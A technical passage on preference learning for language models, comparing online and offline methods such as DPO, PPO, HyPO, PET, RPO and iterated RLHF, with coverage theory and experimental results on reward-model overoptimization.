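Google DeepMind's online policies did better than its offline ones although both depended on the same gold labels. One possible explanation is that the offline data had poor coverage. To measure coverage, let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model behind the dataset gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The dataset covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

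$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

If $C = 2$, the policy gives no response more than twice the probability it had when the data were collected. If $C$ is very large, the policy may often write responses that the dataset hardly contains. A mistake about those responses barely changes the training loss but can ruin the policy.

### Two policies with the same loss

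Take Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' case of three possible responses, and call them A, B and C. Suppose the starting model writes A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million attempts. A dataset sampled from this model will almost certainly compare only A and B. Here are two policies that DPO could produce from it, with $\beta = 0.5$:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss if the rater chose A | Largest ratio to the starting model | KL distance |
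|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| Policy 2 | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.41 | 900,000 | 12.1 |

Both policies are four times as likely to produce A as B, so they have the same DPO loss on every pair in the dataset. But Policy 2 produces C nine times out of ten, and no rater has judged C.

The KL distances are very different. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises KL distance, but its loss compares the policy with the starting model only on the responses in the dataset. To measure the KL distance, a developer has to sample from the policy, and most samples from Policy 2 would be C.

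### What sampling from the policy adds

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved this difference formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. They showed that DPO and IPO need global coverage, meaning that one constant $C$ must hold for every possible policy. In the example, the constant would have to be 1,000,000, because one possible policy always writes response C. If the starting model could never write response C, no finite constant would be large enough. DPO could then return a policy with an infinitely bad value on the KL-penalised objective, even if its implied rewards for responses A and B were almost exactly right.

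This is a worst case, because the theorem proves only that such a policy fits the data, and training may not find it. Language models also give almost every response at least a tiny probability, so in practice the constant is usually enormous rather than infinite.

Song and colleagues showed that local coverage is enough for PPO with a frozen reward model, meaning that the constant has to hold only for policies within a certain KL distance of the starting model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy PPO aims for has a KL distance of at most $2R/\beta$. With scores between −2 and 2 and $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is 8, which rules out Policy 2. Even if the reward model gave C the highest possible score and A and B the lowest, the policy PPO aims for would write C only 0.3% of the time.

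In both cases, the guaranteed limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one is proportional to

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the rewards on the starting model's responses. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be large. A policy that writes C 1% of the time has a KL distance of only 0.08, yet its ratio for C is 10,000. The proof also needs the limit on scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores could send PPO to C as well.

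In this theory, online sampling helps even without new labels, because it lets the developer apply the KL penalty to what the policy now writes. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, a method that trains on the fixed dataset with DPO and samples new responses from the current policy only to estimate the KL penalty. HyPO therefore needs neither a reward model nor more labels.

On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, at 46.4% versus 42.2% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 50.5% versus 44.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its KL distance was also lower, at 27 versus 45 for the smaller model and 49 versus 69 for the larger. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. Some of the benefit of online sampling therefore doesn't require anyone to judge the samples. But HyPO's win rate on summaries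 was below what earlier work reported for PPO.

Moving probability to responses outside the dataset can improve a model. Song and colleagues give an example in which a policy represents three responses as equal steps along a line. Suppose each step adds detail, the starting model gives each response a third of the probability, and raters prefer the second response to the first. If training makes each response about 2.7 times as likely as the one before, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both of the compared responses become less likely, while the most detailed one, which nobody has judged, becomes more likely. This is an improvement if raters want still more detail. Otherwise, it is the same error as extending the engineer's line from x = 3 to x = 10.

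### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a later paper that shares three authors with HyPO, argues that coverage explains only part of the gap between online and offline training. Swamy and colleagues note that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap. SimPO, an offline method with no penalty for leaving the starting model, also does well on several benchmarks. In their own comparison, the online policies outperformed the offline ones even though both used the same form of regularisation.

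Swamy and colleagues also prove that DPO and standard RLHF should end at the same policy, however poor the coverage, if training is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result, which depends on the reward model's scores being bounded while DPO's implied rewards are unbounded. But real reward models and policies usually share an architecture, so Swamy and colleagues looked for another reason why one would be easier to train than the other.

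Their answer is that judging is often simpler than producing. You can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one you have to know which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a limited set of labels may be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that is best under the reward model's simple rule, while DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the labels but aren't best under any simple rule.

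Some evidence suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

They then tried to eliminate the advantage of online training. In one test, they limited summaries to two words, so that writing a summary would be about as simple as judging one. An extra round of online DPO, which had clearly improved offline policies in their other experiments, now raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In another test, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A reward model can't reliably predict this score without access to the human summary, and a policy with that access could copy the summary.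 Online training didn't improve the score, while another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations also fit them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them better. If poor coverage causes the gap, this should also make the gap smaller. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. A better test would change how hard the summaries are to judge while keeping their length and the reward model's accuracy the same.

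Under Swamy and colleagues' account, the gap should also vanish with unlimited labels, because the data would determine the policy directly. But when they trained on different fractions of their dataset, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that closing it for summarisation would take far more labels than they had.

### Coverage that improves between rounds

Unlike the two accounts so far, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) includes fresh labelling. In its theory, the label source judges a new batch of the current policy's responses in every round.

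Suppose C is the best response, and the starting model writes it once in a thousand attempts. A batch of 2,000 pairs (4,000 responses) will contain it about four times. If raters prefer it each time and the updated policy writes it 10% of the time, the next batch of 2,000 pairs will contain it about 400 times. The second batch is much more informative about C, with the same number of labels. If the first batch had only 100 pairs, C would probably not appear at all, and no comparison would train the policy to write it more often.

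Kim and colleagues prove that this improvement continues from round to round if each batch is large enough. Let $C$ now measure how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, $R$ how far apart the two may be, and $\varepsilon$ the remaining error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the total numbers of labels needed are:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

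With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about 100,000 labels in the worst case and online training about 3,900. Both need at least about $C$ labels to get started, so a poor starting model increases the number of labels needed even with fresh labelling. In offline training, poor coverage also increases the number of extra labels needed for each gain in precision, because all the data come from the starting model.

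Under a further condition on how coverage improves, the theory also implies that it is most efficient to collect large batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy needs fine adjustment. In another version, half of each batch comes from a set of responses chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. However, the developer has to solve a separate design problem for every prompt to choose that set.

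These results depend on strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the policy must be a simple model with fixed features that can represent the best policy. The label source must also be correct, because the policy converges to whatever that source prefers. These assumptions let each round train on its own batch, without data from earlier rounds.

Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test the predicted saving in labels. On Reddit summaries, they compared five rounds of online DPO with five passes over the first round's data. The online policy kept improving, while the offline one stopped improving early and then got worse. But the online policy trained on five times as many labelled pairs, and a fixed reward model supplied all the labels.

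*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* reaches a conclusion more favourable to fixed data. "Greedy" here means training on the current reward estimates with a KL penalty but no bonus for exploring. The paper evaluates only the response that the reward model ranks highest, and measures regret, the reward lost when that response is not the best one. With fresh labels, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. With a fixed dataset from the starting model, expected regret falls exponentially as the number of labels grows.

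Both results hold only if the best response beats every other by at least a fixed margin. If that margin is 1 point and the reward model's errors are all below half a point, the model always ranks the best response first and the regret is zero. In language tasks, one response is seldom so clearly the best, as Meta's annotators found with Llama 2. The reward model must also be able to learn the true reward, and the starting model must be able to write the best response. The exponential rate can be very slow if the starting model writes the best response only once in a million attempts. The measure also ignores the other responses that the policy might produce.

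### What these theories make of the shuffled data

Any explanation of the online advantage should also account for a Google DeepMind experiment that shuffled the data from an online run and trained a new policy on it. The new policy still fell short of the online one on three of four datasets, even though its training data included the responses the online policy had written at every stage. If a dataset only needed to cover a good policy, the new policy should have done just as well.

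The result is consistent with Song and colleagues' theory, because the theory requires offline data to cover every possible policy and the shuffled data still covered only the policies that had appeared in one run. But the theory doesn't predict the result or explain why Chatbot Arena was an exception.

The result is harder to explain if the advantage exists only because judging is easier to learn. The proxy judge had labelled the shuffled pairs, so the data already contained whatever simple rule it had learned, and shuffling doesn't remove that information.

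Shuffling the data does not change which policies fit it best. These theories all assume that training finds one of those policies, but each run in the experiment trained for a limited number of steps. The order of the data could have affected how far training got, or which of many equally good fits it reached. Coverage explains why many policies can fit the data equally well, but not why training on shuffled data would reach a worse policy.

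### Pessimistic reward models

A developer who can't collect new labels can still use the existing ones more cautiously. Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1, B at 0 and C at 5, although no label involves C. Changing C's score to −5 would leave the loss on the dataset unchanged. Pessimism means choosing the lower score when both fit the data equally well.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, developed a method for this called PET. It starts with an ordinary reward model $r$ and repeats three steps:

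1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt from the starting model and keep the one that $r$ scores highest.
2. Adjust $r$ to lower that response's score relative to a typical response from a reference version of the same model.
3. In the same adjustment, keep $r$ accurate on the labelled pairs.

Together, these steps minimise

$$V_r(\pi_{64}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda L_{\text{reward}}(r),$$

where $V_r$ is the average score that $r$ gives to a policy's responses, $\pi_{64}$ is best-of-64 sampling with $r$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the labels. In the example, the score of C falls whenever C wins the selection, because no label opposes the change. If the method tried to push A below B, the loss on the labelled pairs would rise. Without that last term, the reward model could make every promising response look bad.

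Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the dataset covers. Collecting four times as many labels halves the bound on this gap. The dataset only has to cover one good policy, whereas Song and colleagues' theorems required it to cover every policy, or every policy nearby.

They tested PET on Reddit summaries using models with 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning the reward model, they froze it and trained policies with PPO. An AI judge, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones:

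| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL distance 9.2) | 7.2% (KL distance 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL distance 11.6) | 40.8% (KL distance 114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. The policy trained on the pessimistic scores moved very far from its starting point and still wrote good summaries, so a large KL distance doesn't have to mean low quality. But it scored only 0.6 points better than ordinary PPO with a penalty. On this task, PET replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it, and using both was worse than using either alone.

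PET did better on a second task, where policies continued film reviews in a positive tone. The same AI model gave the training labels and the final scores, so there was no label error. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

It is not clear why PET worked so far from the starting model. Best-of-64 sampling can move a policy by a KL distance of only about 3.2, so PET searched for overrated responses in a small region, while PPO reached a distance of 114. The theorem covers best-of-n policies, not the PPO policy. A response that the starting model writes once in a million attempts will appear in only about one of every 16,000 sets of 64 samples. PET could easily leave such a response overrated, although lowering the scores of similar responses might also lower its score.

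Pessimism also can't correct label error, because the reward model still has to fit the raters' labels. It can't reveal that an unfamiliar response is good, either. The dataset would be the same whether C were 5 points better than A or 5 points worse. PET would lower C's score in both cases, and the policy would keep writing A. A few labels comparing A with C would show which is better.

Xu and colleagues accept this limit and note that collecting preferences online can overcome it but costs more. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to reduce that cost by combining an existing dataset with newly labelled pairs from the current policy. They prove that this can require fewer new labels than starting without the dataset, even when the old data are too poor for offline training to guarantee a good policy.

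## Changing the judge and the timing of online training

Pessimistic training limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but it doesn't show how much better a policy could be with a correct one. To test this at NVIDIA, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained some policies online with the judge that also defined success, and others online with a reward model learned from that judge's earlier choices. Both groups trained on their own current responses, so the comparison varied the judge but not the age of the samples.

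### The true judge and a learned substitute

The true judge was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a large reward model used in place of human raters. The policies were Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Sun and colleagues had first trained to imitate another Nemotron model. To build the fixed dataset, they had the starting model write several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots. The judge scored the responses, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring one with another picked at random.

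DPO uses only the judge's choice between two responses. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) also uses the difference between their scores. It trains the policy towards

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \eta\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $\eta$ sets its scale. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, $\eta = 1$ and the two responses start out equally likely. If the judge scores the first response 1 point higher, RPO aims for odds of 7.4 to 1 in its favour. If the lead is only 0.1 points, RPO aims for 1.2 to 1, whereas DPO would keep pushing the two responses apart in both cases.

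The table gives results for a version of RPO that compares four responses at a time. The true judge compared each trained policy with its starting model on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval.

| Training | Who scored the responses | Win rate, 8 billion | Win rate, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The true judge, in advance | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Online | The true judge, throughout | 77.9% | 85.5% |
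| Online | The learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |

With the true judge, online training beat offline training by about 5 percentage points. With the learned reward model, online training did much worse than offline training and only a little better than no training. The figures for the larger model come from single runs, but the three methods ranked in the same order at both sizes with a second loss.

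Sun and colleagues also plotted both scores during training with the learned reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the true judge's score fell, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's simulation. Sun and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report by testing them on separate prompts, so the table may not show the full drop.

The learned reward model was trained only on the judge's choices, without the numerical scores that RPO used offline. But offline DPO also used only those choices, and it won 71.6% of comparisons with the smaller model and 82.2% with the larger. So the missing scores can't explain why the learned reward model did so badly.

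In Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by contrast, online training with a learned judge beat offline training. The two projects used different models, judges and losses, so it isn't clear why their results differ. At least in NVIDIA's experiment, sampling from the current policy did not make up for the reward model's weakness.

The true judge scored every new response, which gave the online policies extra information, so their 5-point advantage with that judge isn't purely an effect of timing either. The same judge, Nemotron, also did the final scoring. The win rates therefore measure how well each method does by Nemotron's scores, and people might rate the responses differently.

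*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research experiments from scores given by either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or another copy of Haiku. The paper treats training on Opus's scores as the upper limit but considers it impractical for ordinary use. It measures how much of the gap other methods can close and how many of Opus's judgements they need. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may share blind spots.

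### Three rounds with the true judge

Sun and colleagues repeated the training for three rounds with the 70-billion-parameter model. Each round began from the previous round's policy, which also became the new reference model for the KL penalty. In the online version, the true judge scored new responses throughout the round. In the offline version, the latest policy generated a new set of responses before each round, and the true judge labelled them. That set stayed fixed until the next round.

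Both versions improved with every round. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the online policy's win rate over the original model rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three. Online training generally stayed ahead, but its lead shrank.

The "offline" policy received fresh labels in every round, so the result suggests that a developer can label responses in batches and lose little, provided that the label source judges each new batch. It doesn't show that an old dataset eventually catches up. Some of the narrowing may also be a ceiling effect, since a win rate can't exceed 100%.

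Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training for developers who have a strong reward model or a program that can check answers. For developers who rely on human raters, they recommend building a new preference dataset in each round and training offline on it. This avoids training a policy against an unreliable copy of the raters' judgement. They give Meta's Llama 3 as an example.

### A live AI judge

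People can't compare every pair of responses a policy generates during training, but another language model can. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, as the judge to train the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. At each step, the current policy generated two responses to a prompt, and the judge chose the better one. The policy then trained on the labelled pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. The researchers gave the judge each pair in both orders and averaged its scores.

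PaLM 2-L followed written instructions to choose between responses, so it didn't need its own preference dataset. If its verdicts are taken as the standard, every training step uses fresh labels. The judge was also a separate model from the policy, unlike in methods where a model judges its own responses.

Human raters compared the online DPO policies with policies trained offline on the original human labels. They also rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5.

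| Task | Online won | Tie | Offline won | Average quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

These results are stronger evidence than ratings from the training judge would be, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. The online policies were trained on newer responses, with labels from a different source and many more of them. Training used 128 pairs per step, so a run of 12,000 steps would need about 1.5 million labels.

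The online policies also wrote longer responses, which raters often prefer. To check whether length explained the advantage, Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length. At a given length, raters still gave the online policy's summaries higher scores.

The researchers then changed the size of the judge while keeping the rest of the online training the same. Gemini Pro, another Google model, compared the resulting summaries with those of other policies:

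| Judge during training | Win rate over the starting model | Win rate over offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82% | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% |

All three policies trained on their own latest responses, but only the one with the largest judge beat offline DPO, so the result depended on judge quality. Gemini Pro's evaluations may exaggerate offline DPO's advantage over the policy with the smallest judge, because human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.46 and 3.41. The result also depended on the task, since when Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S to be helpful, even the policy with the smallest judge beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. The largest judge raised this to 89%.

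A more direct test of fresh labels compared two online DPO policies, one judged live by PaLM 2-L and the other scored by a frozen reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's earlier labels. The policy trained with the reward model won less than 30% of the comparisons, according to Gemini Pro. Both policies used the same loss and learned from their current responses, and the labels for both ultimately came from PaLM 2-L. However, the live judge supplied more labels and may have been more capable than the reward model.

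Researchers can also change a live judge's standard without collecting a new dataset. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer responses that were "helpful and very short", the average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 40. Human raters' quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26, still slightly above the starting model's 3.19.

The form of the judgement may also matter. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked an AI judge for numerical scores instead of a choice between two responses. They found that the scores agreed with human judgements better than the choices did. Policies trained on the scores also outperformed those trained with online AI feedback, with GPT-4-Turbo as one of the evaluators.

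### New responses for a fixed judge

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, wrote a recipe for developers who can't afford either human raters or a very large judge. It repeats three steps:

1. The latest policies write pairs of responses to a batch of prompts.
2. A preference model chooses the better response in each pair.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a policy trains on them with DPO.

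Dong and colleagues say that people would ideally judge the responses in the second step. In practice, they trained the preference model once, on a broad mixture of public datasets, and used it in every round. The dataset keeps growing, but the preference model is never updated with human judgments of the new responses. This is online sampling without new human labels, although the paper calls it "online iterative RLHF".

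The preference model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, it chose the right response 98% of the time for ordinary chat and 95% for reasoning, but only 66% for harder chat questions. New samples can't correct this weakness, because the same model labels them.

The recipe also relies on the judge staying accurate as the policy changes. Dong and colleagues note that in Anthropic's 2022 project, the trained policy's probability for a response was on average more than $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times the starting model's. They use this figure to argue against training the policy on a fixed dataset, but training the judge on one has the same problem. They suggest that a reward model generalizes better than a policy to unfamiliar responses, which is similar to Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is easier to learn than writing. Training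 the judge on many datasets should also improve its coverage.

Those extra datasets make the recipe hard to compare with ordinary offline DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) point out in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that a policy should be expected to do better if its judge was trained on more data. Testing the effect of new samples requires starting both methods with the same labels.

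### How old the samples can be

Maths problems allow a cleaner test of the effect of sample age, because a program can check answers equally reliably however far the policy has moved. Lanchantin and colleagues included such a test in their experiments on how often to update the copy of the policy that writes the responses. With an update every 100 steps, for example, the policy could learn from responses up to 99 steps out of date. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

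| Update of the copy | Maths accuracy | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Never | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |

On maths, training on responses the policy had generated up to 100 steps earlier worked as well as training on current ones, but using responses from the starting model lowered the score by about 5 points.

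The chat results are less consistent. Updating every 10 steps kept nearly all of the online advantage on AlpacaEval, but only about two-fifths of it on Arena-Hard. Updating every 100 steps made training unstable with the settings the researchers used for chat. With only 1,000 chat prompts, the policy would have gone through all of them about three times between updates.

The chat runs don't isolate the effect of sample age as well as the maths runs do, because their judge was a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, that could become less accurate as the policy changed. Online training on chat with this judge also lowered accuracy on maths, which the judge didn't check, from 47.4% to 35.0%. A policy that Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both tasks, with a program checking its maths answers, reached 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on maths.

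The timing of updates can affect the KL penalty as well as the samples. In some runs, the reference model was updated at the same time as the copy of the policy that generated the responses, which let the policy move further from its starting point. Part of the benefit could therefore come from the moving reference.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, give some support to this possibility. They added a second KL penalty to PPO that keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, and reduced the weight of the penalty that keeps it close to the starting model. This has the same effect as using a reference model between the recent version and the starting model. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, two versions of this method won 59% and 60% of comparisons with standard PPO. All of these policies trained on their own current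 responses, so newer samples can't explain the improvement.

### New samples from a judge with bad labels

Zhang and colleagues compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO, both starting from the same labels. A gold reward model based on Mistral-7B relabelled pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. For the iterative version, the researchers trained a preference model on those labels and kept it fixed. Each round used a different third of the prompts, and the latest policy generated eight responses to each one. The preference model picked the best and worst responses, and the policy trained on that pair. Both the policy and the preference model had 2.8 billion parameters.

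To find out how much the preference model itself contributed, they also used it to help an offline policy. This policy trained on the old responses, but with a probability in place of each all-or-nothing label:

$$\text{target} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the recorded winner is better, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. If $\hat{p} = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 80%, compared with DPO's target of 100%. The policy therefore learns less from a close decision than from a clear one.

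The researchers repeated the comparison after reversing some of the labels at random. In every case, the gold reward model scored the finished policies. Each figure below is the average of a policy's win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | Offline with probabilities | Iterative, round 1 | Iterative, round 2 | Iterative, round 3 |
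|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With correct labels, the preference model's probabilities closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. The rest of the gap could come from newer samples or from training on the best and worst of eight responses. In a larger test with Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that their offline method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took roughly half the computing time.

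A separate preference model may help partly because it is less prone to learning wrong labels. When the researchers trained on randomly reversed labels, a policy acting as its own preference model could memorise them all, while a separate preference model of the same size could not. Enough random errors can still make the separate model unreliable. With 45% of the labels reversed, the iterative policy got worse in every round and ended up winning only 17% of comparisons with the model it started from.

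Its samples were as recent in that run as in the successful one. The difference was that the preference model had learned from almost random labels, and each round trained the policy on more of that model's mistakes. Offline DPO used the same labels but did less damage. Labels from the gold reward model on the new responses could have exposed the preference model's errors, but the iterative runs did not include any.

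## Four rounds of simulated relabelling

Gao and colleagues used their single-round simulation in 2022 to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Wolf and colleagues tested this directly in 2025 by collecting new labels from a gold judge in each of four rounds.

### What the formula predicts

The estimate starts from the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later reused for offline training:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

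Here $R$ is again the gain in gold reward, and $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. A larger $a$ makes the reward rise faster, and a larger $b$ makes it peak sooner and fall more steeply.

Suppose a developer wants to move the policy a total distance $d$, but splits the journey into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Every round covers a distance of $d/k$. If each new reward model is as good at the start of its round as the first one was, each round earns

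$$\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right).$$

Adding up $k$ such rounds cancels the $k$ in front, and $\log(d/k)$ is the same as $\log d - \log k$, so the total is

$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k).$$

Splitting the journey therefore adds $b\,d \log k$ to the gold reward. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ and a total distance of 12 (a KL distance of 144), the formula gives:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
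|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.68 | 6.73 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.26 | 10.05 |

A single round gains only 0.07 because it goes far beyond the peak. A developer who stopped at the peak, at a distance of 4.5, would have gained 1.8, so that is the fair comparison for the four-round total.

The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, although the policy's responses change between rounds. It also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of 3 make 12. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their own runs without a KL penalty, where the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew at a roughly constant rate.

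The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. In the example, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 3.3 points, so a thousand rounds would gain 33. The predicted gain keeps growing because the curve is infinitely steep at a distance of zero. Gao and colleagues say the curve probably doesn't describe the first steps of training. They expect the prediction to fail below some minimum distance per round but don't know what that distance is.

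The formula also leaves out the number of labels. For $a$ and $b$ to stay constant, each reward model presumably needs about as many labels as the first, so four rounds use four times as many labels as one. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, extra labels on the starting model's responses also raised the gold reward. If quadrupling those labels lowered $b$ from 0.4 to 0.18, one round would do as well as the four in the example. Gao and colleagues could not fit the effect of dataset size on $a$ and $b$ as neatly as the effect of reward-model size, so the formula doesn't show whether the labels are better used in one round or four.

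### How Wolf and colleagues set up the experiment

Wolf and colleagues followed the usual cycle of iterated RLHF, using a gold judge to supply the labels and PPO to train the policy. They started each new reward model from the same original model, regardless of which labels it trained on.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, all from the Pythia family. The gold judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for simulating RLHF without paying human raters. The prompts came from the same toolkit. The judge's size matters because a real rater's preferences are presumably too complicated for a reward model to copy perfectly, and a reward model as large as the judge might copy the judge too closely.

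In each round, the judge labelled one pair of responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of each version with eight random seeds, except one version that had four because of limited computing power. They tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

Two of these settings made overoptimization likely. The weight on the KL penalty was 0.0001, so a policy at a KL distance of 200 lost just 0.02 points of reward. 1,000 labels is also about half of what Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance, although the threshold could differ for other models and prompts.

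### From collapse to plateau

In round one, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the earlier simulation. Beyond a KL distance of about 200, it collapsed below zero. By round four, the policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score at these distances, whichever way Wolf and colleagues had combined the labels. The reward model's scores had also moved much closer to the judge's. Wolf and colleagues plot these results but don't list the values.

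For most versions, the gains became small after the third round, and every version still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Of the possibilities Wolf and colleagues started with, the results best fit a real but incomplete repair. They don't look like a postponement, because the later policies did better at the same KL distances where the first one had failed.

More rounds are not guaranteed to close the remaining gap. Wolf and colleagues connect their experiment to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later receive. A theorem from that field shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

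Average scores can also hide errors about the best responses, which matter most because the policy is trained to produce them. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared each reward model's full distribution of scores with the gold judge's, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In each round, the two distributions became more alike at first, then diverged again at high KL distances. They diverged fastest in round one, but the later reward models also became less accurate far from the starting policy.

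This measure compares the distributions of the two models' scores, but it doesn't check whether the models give the same score to the same response. If the judge scored two responses 0 and 2 and the reward model scored them 2 and 0, the distributions would be identical.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

Wolf and colleagues varied three choices: which labels to keep, which reward models to keep, and where to start the policy.

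| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The latest round's only | No collapse, but lower gold scores than with all the labels |
| Labels | An equal sample from every round, 1,000 in total | Slightly better than the latest round's |
| Labels | All of them | Highest gold scores, especially at KL distances from 50 to 200 |
| Reward models | The latest only | Much better than round one |
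| Reward models | Average of all models' scores | Similar to the latest only, but better with larger reward models |
| Reward models | Lowest of all models' scores | Close to keeping all the labels, with larger reward models |
| Reward models | One model with averaged parameters | Similar to the latest only |
| Policy | Restart from the original model | Most reliable |
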